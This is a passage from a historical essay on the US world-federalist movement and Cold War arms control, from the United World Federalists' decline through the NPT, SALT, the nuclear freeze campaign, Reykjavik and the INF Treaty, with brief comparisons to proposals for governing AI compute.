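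Another poll from the same month makes the support for federation even harder to interpret. According to the CIA's *Surveys of World Opinion* (1948), which reproduces a Gallup bulletin, 65% of Americans wanted a permanent military alliance with Western Europe. If both figures are right, at least 28% of the public supported both the alliance and the federation. The UWF's federation would have included the Soviet Union, while the alliance was widely understood to be against it. Supporting both wasn't quite contradictory, since a person might want protection until a federation was ready, but a government had to decide which to pursue. The United States joined the North Atlantic alliance a year later.

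Few Americans were thinking hard about world government. When Gallup asked in October 1945 for the most important problem of the coming year, 42% named jobs, 7% named world peace and 2% named control of the atomic bomb. Eberhart reports that in 1946 a third of the public could not say, even in the vaguest terms, what the UN was for. That summer, 78% answered yes or no when Gallup asked whether to turn the UN into a world government, so at least 11% of Americans had an opinion on the change without being able to say what the UN did.

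These majorities were real in the sense that most Americans did not object in principle to a much stronger world organisation. Politicians therefore had room to support one, but very little pressure to do so. Answers to the more specific questions suggested that support would fall once opponents began to describe what Americans would have to give up.

### The order of the decline

Historians have blamed the movement's collapse on distrust of the Soviet Union, the Korean War, accusations of disloyalty and the federalists' own mistakes. The dates help separate these causes.

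| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1946 | 58% of Americans think Russia is trying to become the ruling power of the world |
| February 1947 | The UWF starts with about 18,000 members |
| October 1947 | 76% think Russia wants to be the ruling power |
| June 1948 | The Senate endorses work for peace within the existing UN Charter |
| 1949 | The UWF has 45,000 members, and its resolution has 22 sponsors in the Senate |
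| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb |
| February 1950 | The Senate holds hearings on world federation |
| June 1950 | The Korean War begins |
| June 1951 | The UWF accepts a partial federation in case the Soviet Union stays out |
| 1951 | The UWF has about 40,000 members |
| June 1952 | A Senate committee votes to deny funds to bodies that promote world government |
| 1956 | The UWF has about 17,000 members |

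Distrust of the Soviet Union came first, and it did not stop the movement from growing. Suspicion rose by 18 points between June 1946 and the autumn of 1947, when Gallup reported the 76% figure. Over the next two years, the UWF more than doubled its membership, even as communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Fear of war may even have helped the UWF recruit, since the federalists were offering a way to prevent it. The share of Americans who expected to be at war within ten years rose from 36% to 48% between September 1946 and April 1947.

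Congress, however, had a serious alternative to world government before the UWF's resolution arrived. In June 1948 the U.S. Senate (1948) passed the Vandenberg Resolution, advising the president to pursue collective security within the existing UN Charter. In the resolution, which prepared the way for the Atlantic alliance, the Senate sought limits on the veto only by voluntary agreement.

The House held hearings on the federalist resolution on 12 and 13 October 1949, according to the U.S. House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950). The Senate's hearings ran over nine days between 2 and 20 February 1950, and the magazine Time counted eight proposals for reorganising the world. Besides the UWF and the Atlantic Union Committee, the senators heard from the editor of *Foreign Affairs*, who wanted the UN's "faithful members" to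 work around the Soviet veto, and from the bridge champion Ely Culbertson, who wanted an international force drawn mainly from small nations. James Warburg's prediction that world government would come "by consent or by conquest" is highlighted in the archive entry for the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Revision of the United Nations Charter* (1950).

The State Department's witness, John Hickerson, did the most damage by asking about details. He asked whether Americans would accept a common currency and common taxes, and whether they would let their representatives be a minority in a world parliament. Some of this was unfair to the UWF, whose limited plan did not include a common currency. But the plan did raise the question of being in the minority, and an honest federalist had to say that Americans would accept it. By the end the senators were allowing witnesses five minutes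 each, and Time expected them to settle for a statement of support for the UN as it stood. Congress never adopted the federalist resolution.

All of this happened four months before North Korea invaded the South, so the Korean War cannot explain why the senators lost interest. Senator Joseph McCarthy's accusations cannot explain it either, because he made his first famous speech about communists in the State Department on 9 February, in the middle of the hearings.

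Accusations of disloyalty predated McCarthy's campaign, though. Veterans' groups and patriotic societies used the same Senate hearings to call the UWF subversive. Even federalists had begun to avoid people whose politics might draw suspicion. In September 1948 several federalist groups dissociated themselves from a new Foundation for World Government because they expected one of its trustees to be Henry Wallace, the former commerce secretary, who was running for president from the left.

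The attacks spread after the hearings. State legislatures began to withdraw their earlier resolutions, and by early 1952 Virginia's senate had decided that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty", which its advocates had always intended. In June 1952 the Senate Appropriations Committee, led by Pat McCarran, approved a ban on funds for any organisation that promoted world government or world citizenship, even indirectly. The ban's main target was UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, rather than the UWF.

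Individual members of the United World Federalists (UWF) were also attacked. A Methodist minister who had started a chapter was accused of helping the communists. A California schoolteacher was called a communist in a radio broadcast because of her membership, and in 1953 she won more than $50,000 in damages. Most people in her position could not have counted on winning such a case, and it was much easier to leave the UWF.

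The charge of communism was also wrong. American communists stayed away from the movement because Moscow regarded world government as a "reactionary utopia" and insisted on national sovereignty. Soviet radio called Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism".

The UWF lost only about 11% of its members between 1949 and 1951, despite the Soviet bomb, the hearings, the start of the Korean War and McCarthy's rise. It lost nearly 60% of the remainder over the next five years. The defeat in Congress therefore came well before the organisation's collapse, and the two probably had different causes.

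### Did the federalists defeat themselves?

Yoder puts part of the blame on the UWF. He thinks American liberals tend to suspend their principles in a crisis because they doubt those principles can survive one. The federalists had built their case on the claim that nationalism was the great danger to humanity. When nationalists attacked them, they tried to prove they were good Americans instead of using that argument.

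His best example is an evening in Hagerstown, Maryland, which the UWF's journal described in April 1953. Under pressure from the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, the local Junior Chamber of Commerce had withdrawn its sponsorship of a UWF play about world government. When a Legion official spoke after the performance, Norman Cousins, by then the UWF's president, answered that his real flag was the American one and that he had once given an anti-communist speech at the State Department's request. Nobody paid much attention to the play. Cousins later said that the UWF "was strongest when its message was purest".

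The dates give this argument some support. In 1950 the UWF reaffirmed that a federation must be open to everyone, and in June 1951 it made its exception for a Soviet refusal. Most of the members left after that. Meyer had also left by the end of 1951 to work for the CIA. Yoder treats his move as a parable of the whole movement, but one man's career is weak evidence for that.

Compromise does not seem to have driven people away from the movement. The founding statement of the United World Federalists (UWF) in 1947 already endorsed the work of the UN, which many federalists considered useless, and the organisation still grew quickly. The members who rebelled in 1951 were students who wanted a larger share of the money rather than a return to principle, and their declaration called for removing communists from any leadership of the movement. If compromise had been the problem, the groups that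 refused it should have done better, but the people's convention in Geneva had mostly empty seats.

Fear of being called a communist is a simpler explanation for the loss of members. The UWF's defensive replies may have made this worse by treating the accusation as serious, but it is hard to say how much because the attacks and the retreat happened at the same time.

Until at least 1949, the federalists could still recruit members, win referendums and gain the support of 22 senators. The rival explanation, that the Cold War left them no room, is therefore too strong for American politics. It is much more convincing as an explanation of why they didn't achieve world government, because any amendment to the Charter needed Soviet ratification and Moscow had opposed world government since before the UWF existed.

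The Soviet government had good reasons to refuse as well as bad ones. In 1948 the editor of the *Christian Century*, an American Protestant magazine, pointed out that Moscow could see the loss of its veto as a step towards a legalised atomic attack on the Soviet Union, approved by an assembly in which the United States controlled far more votes. Two years later Hickerson raised the same fear from the American side, asking whether Americans would accept being a minority. The Soviet Union was already a minority, and under majority rule at least one of the two had to expect to lose important votes. Neither was willing to disarm and then be outvoted.

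The State Department had become blunter about world federation by August 1950, when Francis Russell, its director of public affairs, spoke to a meeting of the United World Federalists (UWF) in Washington. He said the Soviet Union had never had any intention of joining a federation that a believer in democracy could accept. A bolder UWF might have answered him better and kept more of its members through the 1950s, but it had no means of changing Stalin's position.

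## What the Cold War rivals could agree on, 1953 to 1985

By the end of the summer of 1953, both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and neither seriously expected the other to hand its arsenal to an international authority. Over the next three decades they made much narrower agreements. The table lists the main ones, using the scale of authority from level 1 (communication) to level 5 (a general government above states).

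| Agreement | Level | How states checked compliance | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | 3 | Agency inspectors, at plants a state had agreed to open | States that took nuclear help through the agency or accepted inspection in some other deal |
| Hotline, June 1963 | 1 | Nothing to check | The two superpowers |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 2 | Each state's own aircraft, seismometers and satellites | All who joined, but France and China stayed out |
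| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 | Agency inspectors at civilian plants | About 130 states by 1985, though only those without nuclear weapons had to admit inspectors |
| SALT I agreement on missile launchers, 1972 | 2 | Satellites and other national means | The two superpowers |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 2 | Satellites and other national means | The two superpowers |

None of these agreements obliged either superpower to let foreign inspectors onto its own territory.

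### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that governments give some of their uranium and other bomb material to a new international agency, which would distribute it for use in power stations, medicine and farming. Like the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, the agency would have held this material, but states would have kept their mines, plants and bombs.

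Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much fissile material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. Molotov objected, correctly, that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. The Soviet Union later helped draft the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) anyway, and the agency began work in Vienna in 1957.

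The fuel bank was little used because both superpowers preferred to supply their friends directly. Inspection became the agency's more important job. Its board can find a state in violation by majority vote, which gives it a little supranational authority. But the board's main recourse is to report the violation to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Inspectors were also limited to projects that the agency had assisted or that a government had placed under agency safeguards.

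The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha complained during the drafting that countries needing help would have to accept inspectors, while countries with their own bomb programmes would not. He was right about who would be inspected, although his government also had an interest in avoiding inspection. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that the agency did not inspect.

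### Plans for general disarmament

Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, still wanted a much stronger UN. Their 1958 book, *World Peace through World Law*, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Under their plan, an assembly weighted by population would make binding law on disarmament, and no state would have a veto. All countries would cut their forces by a tenth each year for ten years, while a UN force of several hundred thousand volunteers took over keeping the peace.

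This was a level 5 plan, limited to preventing war, like the United World Federalists' programme. The equal yearly cuts were a serious answer to the staging problem because no state would have had to give up everything at once, but they did not address the Soviet fear of being outvoted. No government proposed the plan.

Governments did adopt some of the same language. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called for "general and complete disarmament" at the UN in 1959. Two years later John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated principles for reaching it. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961) left each state only the non-nuclear forces it needed for internal order. A new disarmament organisation would have "unrestricted access without veto" to all places it needed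 to inspect. States would also supply a UN peace force able to suppress any illegal use of arms, which put the goal close to level 5.

The timing of the principles is surprising, because East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August and the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear tests on 1 September, less than three weeks before the two sides finished the principles. They could probably agree because the principles committed neither side to disarm. Secretary of State Dean Rusk stressed while approving them that this was "not a disarmament agreement or plan", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State*. The two governments could not even agree on which countries should take part in the talks that were supposed to follow.

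McCloy and Zorin had also left out the hardest question, which was whether inspectors should check the weapons a state kept as well as those it destroyed. McCloy wanted a sentence saying they should, but Zorin refused, so McCloy put it in a separate letter. Suppose a state declares 1,000 missiles and promises to destroy 400. Inspectors who only watch the destruction can confirm that 400 are gone, but they can't tell whether 600 or 900 remain. To find out, they would have to search the bases of a country that still needed those missiles for its defence. Khrushchev had already told McCloy in July that verification should correspond to each stage of disarmament, according to the summary in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). In practice this meant allowing full inspection only when few weapons were left.

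The Soviet Union and the United States both submitted detailed drafts to a new disarmament committee in the spring of 1962. The Soviet draft would have eliminated all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, while the American one would have cut major weapons by 30%. The talks on general disarmament produced no treaty.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for several days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles. In exchange, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

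The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was supposed to include UN inspection, but Fidel Castro refused to let inspectors into the country. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that the Americans could count them from the air and sea. Even after this scare, the superpowers relied on a check that revealed almost nothing except the missiles.

Communication during the Cuban missile crisis had been dangerously slow. Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", which required no arms limits or other concessions from either side.

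The test ban was harder to agree on. Negotiators had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but seismometer readings were not always enough to distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviets were offering three visits a year and the Americans were asking for seven. Compromising on the number would probably not have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about what inspectors could do when they arrived.

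In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators dropped the ban on underground tests from the treaty and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public for years, but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it.

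Fear of war had helped to produce two agreements in ten months. This supports the view in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, that arms control is possible in tense periods too. The crisis made the superpowers' leaders more willing to sign agreements they could already verify, but it did not resolve their dispute over inspection or move either side above level 2.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

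Washington and Moscow had a stronger common interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Concern about relative gains helped the superpowers agree here, because they were protecting a lead over everyone else.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, allowed states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, although the last two did not join until 1992. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and provided no inspectors to verify it.

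West Germany, Italy and Japan complained that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, and that their American and British competitors would not be inspected. The United States and Britain offered to open some civilian plants to inspectors. The Soviet Union did not make a similar offer until 1982 and admitted its first inspectors in 1985, and none of the three countries opened a weapons plant.

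Many states without nuclear weapons had their own reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had no plan to build a bomb and wanted assurance about their neighbours, and several lived under American or Soviet protection. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join and were not invaded for it. Still, more powerful states were generally less exposed to inspection. This matters for present-day proposals to limit AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), for example, cites the treaty and the IAEA as models, but neither has ever made a great power stop building nuclear weapons.

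### Why inspection was so hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman explain this record with the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections close enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that deters cheating reduces each side's security by less than that side gains by not arming.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a state gains 30 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if it is caught. If $m$ is the chance of detection, cheating does not pay when

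$$30(1-m) \le 10m, \quad \text{or} \quad m \ge 75\%$$

Suppose also that spies alone give each side a 55% chance of catching the other, so inspectors have to add 20 percentage points. Each side saves 10 by not arming.

Inspectors at civilian uranium plants learn little else of military value. If each added point of detection reduces the inspected state's security by 0.2, the 20 points reduce it by 4. That is less than the 10 the state saves, so a deal is feasible. At missile bases in a secretive country, each point might reduce security by 0.8. The 20 points would then reduce it by 16, and the state would be better off in an arms race.

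Under the second deal, no level of openness is both safe to allow and enough to deter cheating. Milder inspection that raised the chance of detection by ten percentage points, to 65%, would bring a loss of only 8, but a cheater could still expect to gain 4.

How much inspectors need to see, and how much their visits expose, depends heavily on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, distinguish two features of equipment with both civilian and military uses. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access. If the equipment is also integrated into the rest of the armed forces and the economy, each visit exposes more. Large warships were easy to tell from civilian ships, but the bombers of the 1930s were hard to tell from airliners.

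There is good evidence that officials thought in these terms. A 1951 CIA report cited by Coe and Vaynman warned that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but American disclosures more dangerous. In 1955 Moscow rejected Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, under which each country would photograph the other from the air, and called it spying. Yet in 1959 it accepted inspection throughout Antarctica, where it had no military secrets. The trade-off can explain why Moscow accepted inspection in one case and rejected it in the other, which a general hostility to inspectors cannot.

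The same problem can arise for a weak state. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s largely because the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Neutral inspectors could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq, so Saddam had reason to be suspicious.

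Coe and Vaynman's boldest claim is that rivals could always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. This seems too strong, because their model assumes that a state arms only to get better terms from its rival, so better terms can always secure restraint. But a government may also want a weapon for prestige or to stay in power at home. Governments can use stated fears about inspection as an excuse, too, and American officials sometimes proposed inspections they expected Moscow to refuse. The model explains more convincingly which arms rivals limit than whether they want to limit any.

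### SALT and the satellites

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are a useful test of what the superpowers could agree on, because they had failed at something similar a few years earlier. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's government proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, verified by inspectors. Moscow refused the inspectors, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept inspectors either. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two SALT agreements that required no inspectors.

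Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellite photography. In the example above, suppose satellites raise each side's own chance of detecting cheating from 55% to 80%. That exceeds the 75% threshold, so neither side needs inspectors and the danger of inspection no longer matters.

The terms of the agreement fit this explanation well. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not see every missile, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. The first agreement froze land-based launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

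Satellites were probably necessary for SALT, but rough equality in long-range missiles may have been just as necessary. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space since 1960, so it already had some ability to monitor Soviet forces by satellite when the earlier freeze proposal failed. In 1964 it had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. Moscow therefore had good reason to refuse even if inspection had carried no risk. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up.

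SALT's verification made trust less necessary. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), an essay from ControlAI, a group campaigning for limits on AI, credits it with building trust, which is less accurate. Each side also kept competing in what the other could not count, such as the number of warheads on each missile. A photograph of a silo does not show that number, and the agreement did not limit it. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon did the same.

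The second agreement, the ABM Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites, and later to one. Each side accepted leaving its own cities exposed because it expected the other to answer a strong defence by building more missiles. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration meant the treaty to reduce arms, make war less likely and give it an advantage over Moscow. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's model, which covers whether a deal can be verified safely, while Maurer explains why particular officials wanted one.

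A second SALT treaty followed in 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. Three years later the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that the treaty was still on the Senate's calendar, with no plans to consider it further.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

By then a mass movement was demanding a simpler agreement. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, suggested that peace groups stop asking only the United States to halt its weapons programmes and instead call on both superpowers to do so. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

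President Ronald Reagan took office the following January. He began a large military build-up, and members of his administration talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Support for the freeze then grew very quickly.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 |
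| June 1982 | Rally in New York | Nearly a million people |
| August 1982 | US House of Representatives | Failed by two votes |
| Autumn 1982 | Ballots in ten states | Passed in nine |
| May 1983 | US House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| Autumn 1983 | US Senate | Rejected |

The local results and the size of the rally come from Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Wittner also counts 2.3 million petition signatures and endorsements from more than 370 city councils and from one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. The Catholic bishops, most large Protestant churches and 25 national unions supported the freeze. The campaign therefore had broad elite support outside the executive branch, on a scale the world federalists never had.

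Some accounts exaggerate how many people voted on the freeze in 1982. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, writes that more than a third of the nation's electorate did. Wittner says, more carefully, that the ballots covered about a third of the electorate. According to the anti-nuclear group Nukewatch, some 18 million people voted, or roughly one American adult in nine, and 10.7 million of them (about 60%) said yes. That was still a remarkable number of voters for a question of foreign policy.

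Polls gave higher figures. In five national polls from 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost unchanged from the year before. In a New York Times/CBS poll reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), support was also 72%, but it fell to 30% if a freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, which was Reagan's main argument against one.

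Reagan's administration campaigned hard against the nuclear freeze. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Officials toured the country to speak against it, and Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House's public liaison office, organised a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort". Reagan said foreign agents had helped start the freeze campaign, but the FBI found no Soviet control over it.

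These attacks seem to have had a limited effect on opinion. After the November ballots, a TIME poll found that 32% of Americans saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38% in June. National support for a freeze itself held up. In California, however, the measure passed by only 52% to 48% after its supporters spent about $2 million on advertisements, according to Maar.

Congress was much less committed to a freeze than the polls implied. The House's 1983 freeze resolution was non-binding, and Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a set time, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Within weeks, Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. It had held up that money for about five months, since the previous December, a delay that Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983)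 credited the freeze movement with inspiring in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*.

The movement also had trouble making the freeze a deciding issue in presidential elections. Most voters apparently liked the idea, but many also liked Reagan. In western Massachusetts in 1980, the freeze won in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried. In 1984, the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost 49 states.

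The proposal had awkward support abroad from the Soviet Union. NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* reported that more than 100 governments voted for a freeze at the UN in late 1982, and that the Soviet Union said it agreed. Moscow had already deployed hundreds of new medium-range missiles, many of them aimed at Western Europe, while the missiles NATO planned in response were not due until the end of 1983. A freeze would have let Moscow keep its new missiles while stopping NATO from deploying its own. The American objection about relative gains was therefore partly fair, even though the two countries' total arsenals were roughly equal.

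The freeze would also have been difficult to verify. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, but verifying a ban on production would have required monitoring factories, where both sides kept many other secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the campaign asked for a deal that needed inspectors when both governments thought inspection too dangerous.

### Did the freeze change policy?

Historians disagree about how much the movement achieved, and Wittner thinks it was far more successful than it looked. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "arms control remains an issue" he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner also argues that Western peace groups influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the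 Soviet leader in 1985.

Maar agrees that the movement mattered but puts more weight on how the White House took over its message. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a missile shield, and promised that it could make nuclear weapons obsolete. Some of his allies had recommended such a programme to undercut the freeze. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, Martin Anderson and Annelise Anderson, explain Reagan's later policy mainly by his own long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson have directly disputed the movement's influence.

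There is strong evidence that the nuclear freeze campaign changed the Reagan administration's language. White House memos show officials following the campaign closely and advising one another to borrow its words, and Reagan's remark to Shultz connects his thinking to public pressure. The evidence that the campaign changed weapons policy before 1985 is much weaker. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner traces the first effects of protest to early 1981, when the administration was debating whether to resume talks on missiles in Europe. But the pressure he describes came from West European leaders, and the freeze movement was not yet a national force in the United States.

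Reagan's own convictions and public pressure could both have mattered, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons would have found it easier to say so when most voters agreed. Neither was enough to produce a treaty. NATO began deploying its new missiles in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. The two governments did not resume negotiations on nuclear arms until March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power.

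## The end of the Cold War and the institutions that followed, 1985 to 2026

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In September 1986 his government and 34 others agreed in Stockholm on rules for military exercises in Europe. Any of these governments could send inspectors to check a suspicious troop movement, and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never before accepted inspection of its armed forces on its own soil.

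Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military. He also did not expect the West to attack, so secrecy was less valuable. In the earlier example of missile bases, inspections reduced the host's security by 16 and saved it 10. If the host's leaders come to think their rival is half as likely to exploit what inspectors see, the loss drops to 8 and the same inspections are worth accepting.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. According to the Nuclear Museum, the first of three stages would have halved intercontinental missiles over five to eight years and ended the testing of space weapons. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that President Reagan welcomed it.

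### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. In their briefing book, American officials assumed that the talks would at best produce a limit on missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Reykjavik File* (2006). Gorbachev, however, had told his staff to prepare for a breakthrough.

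By the last afternoon the two sides' drafts were close. The table compares them, using the U.S. Department of State's record of the session, *Cold War* (1986).

| Issue | Reagan's final text | Gorbachev's text |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, which limits missile defences | Neither side leaves for ten years | The same |
| First five years | Long-range nuclear arms fall by half | The same |
| Next five years | All ballistic missiles go | All long-range nuclear arms go, including bombers |
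| Testing of missile defences | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits | Tests of space components only in laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences | The two sides negotiate a solution |

The Soviet Union was strongest in land-based missiles, while the United States was ahead in bombers and cruise missiles, so a ban on ballistic missiles alone would have favoured the Americans. When Gorbachev pressed this point, Reagan said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Secretary of State George Shultz said, "Let's do it." They agreed that their negotiators in Geneva would draft the agreement and that Gorbachev would sign it in the United States.

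Gorbachev then returned to missile defence, and the talks broke down over whether testing should be confined to the "laboratory", as he wanted. Reagan wanted to test the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, outdoors, and he had promised Americans that he would not give it up. He asked why anyone would object to a missile defence once the missiles were gone, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev found the offer ridiculous because the United States would not even share milking machines.

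A good answer to Reagan's question is that a shield could have threatened the Soviet Union in the years before the last missile was gone. Suppose a shield can stop 1,000 warheads. Against 10,000 Soviet warheads, it makes little difference. Once cuts have reduced the Soviet force to 1,000, it could stop all of them, and a president who had finished testing it could break the agreement and keep the remaining American missiles. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys would defeat a shield cheaply, but the Soviet Union would have been giving up the means to do this as it scrapped its missiles. This was another version of the staging problem. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

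Both leaders also worried about critics at home. Reagan said he would be badly hurt politically and asked for the concession as a favour. Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool. (Accounts of their parting words conflict. In Klein's version Gorbachev told Reagan that he didn't want a deal, but in the Soviet transcript Reagan said this to Gorbachev.)

Savranskaya and Blanton write that Reagan and Gorbachev almost achieved a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and the two were certainly close to signing a page of text. On 30 October Gorbachev discussed a new position with the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that would have allowed tests in the air and on the ground but not in space. By then the Americans were retreating. A directive Reagan signed on 3 November kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out abolition, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that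 giving up even the missiles would require much more spending on conventional forces. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, soon weakened Reagan and led his national security adviser to resign.

Even a signed agreement would have left abolition a long way off. The leaders hardly mentioned verification in the final session, although a few hidden warheads would be far more valuable in a disarmed world than they were in 1986. Britain, France and China had not agreed to give up their arsenals, and 34 American senators could have blocked any treaty. If Reagan had accepted the word "laboratory", deep cuts would probably have come a few years earlier than they did.

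### The INF Treaty and Gorbachev's UN speech

In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles had to wait for one on missile defence. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and the US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The treaty banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

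Each side's inspectors watched the destruction, visited former missile bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of the other side's factories. This was level 3 of the scale (limits with international inspection), although the inspectors worked for the two governments rather than an international body. The total ban made their work easier because a single missile of the banned type would prove a violation. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had used the same reasoning about atomic plants in 1946.

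The Americans found inspection harder to accept than they had expected. They had asked for the right to visit any suspect site, but when Moscow showed it was willing, American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers began to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings. Washington narrowed its demand in August 1987. The talks on chemical weapons went similarly. The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. By 1991 the Americans wanted a weaker version, and it appears they had made some of their proposals counting on the Soviet Union to refuse.

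Relations had improved greatly by the spring of 1988, when a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan whether he still thought he was in an "evil empire". *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the summits, quotes his reply that he had been talking about "another time, another era".

 Gorbachev, who according to *Geneva to Moscow* had privately urged him to make such a statement, answered, "Right."

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whatever the West did. This commitment was more convincing than a pledge of peaceful intentions, because a government planning an invasion would have needed the tanks. He also called for a stronger UN and a "new world order", but he wanted to reach that order by consensus and did not offer to give up the Soviet veto.

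The Security Council worked unusually well for a time. In November 1990 it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait by 12 votes to 2, with China abstaining. Governments volunteered the troops, as they had for Korea in 1950. In 1992 the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked members to negotiate agreements to make armed forces available to the Council, as provided for in Article 43 of the Charter. None did, although the five permanent members had seldom been on better terms.

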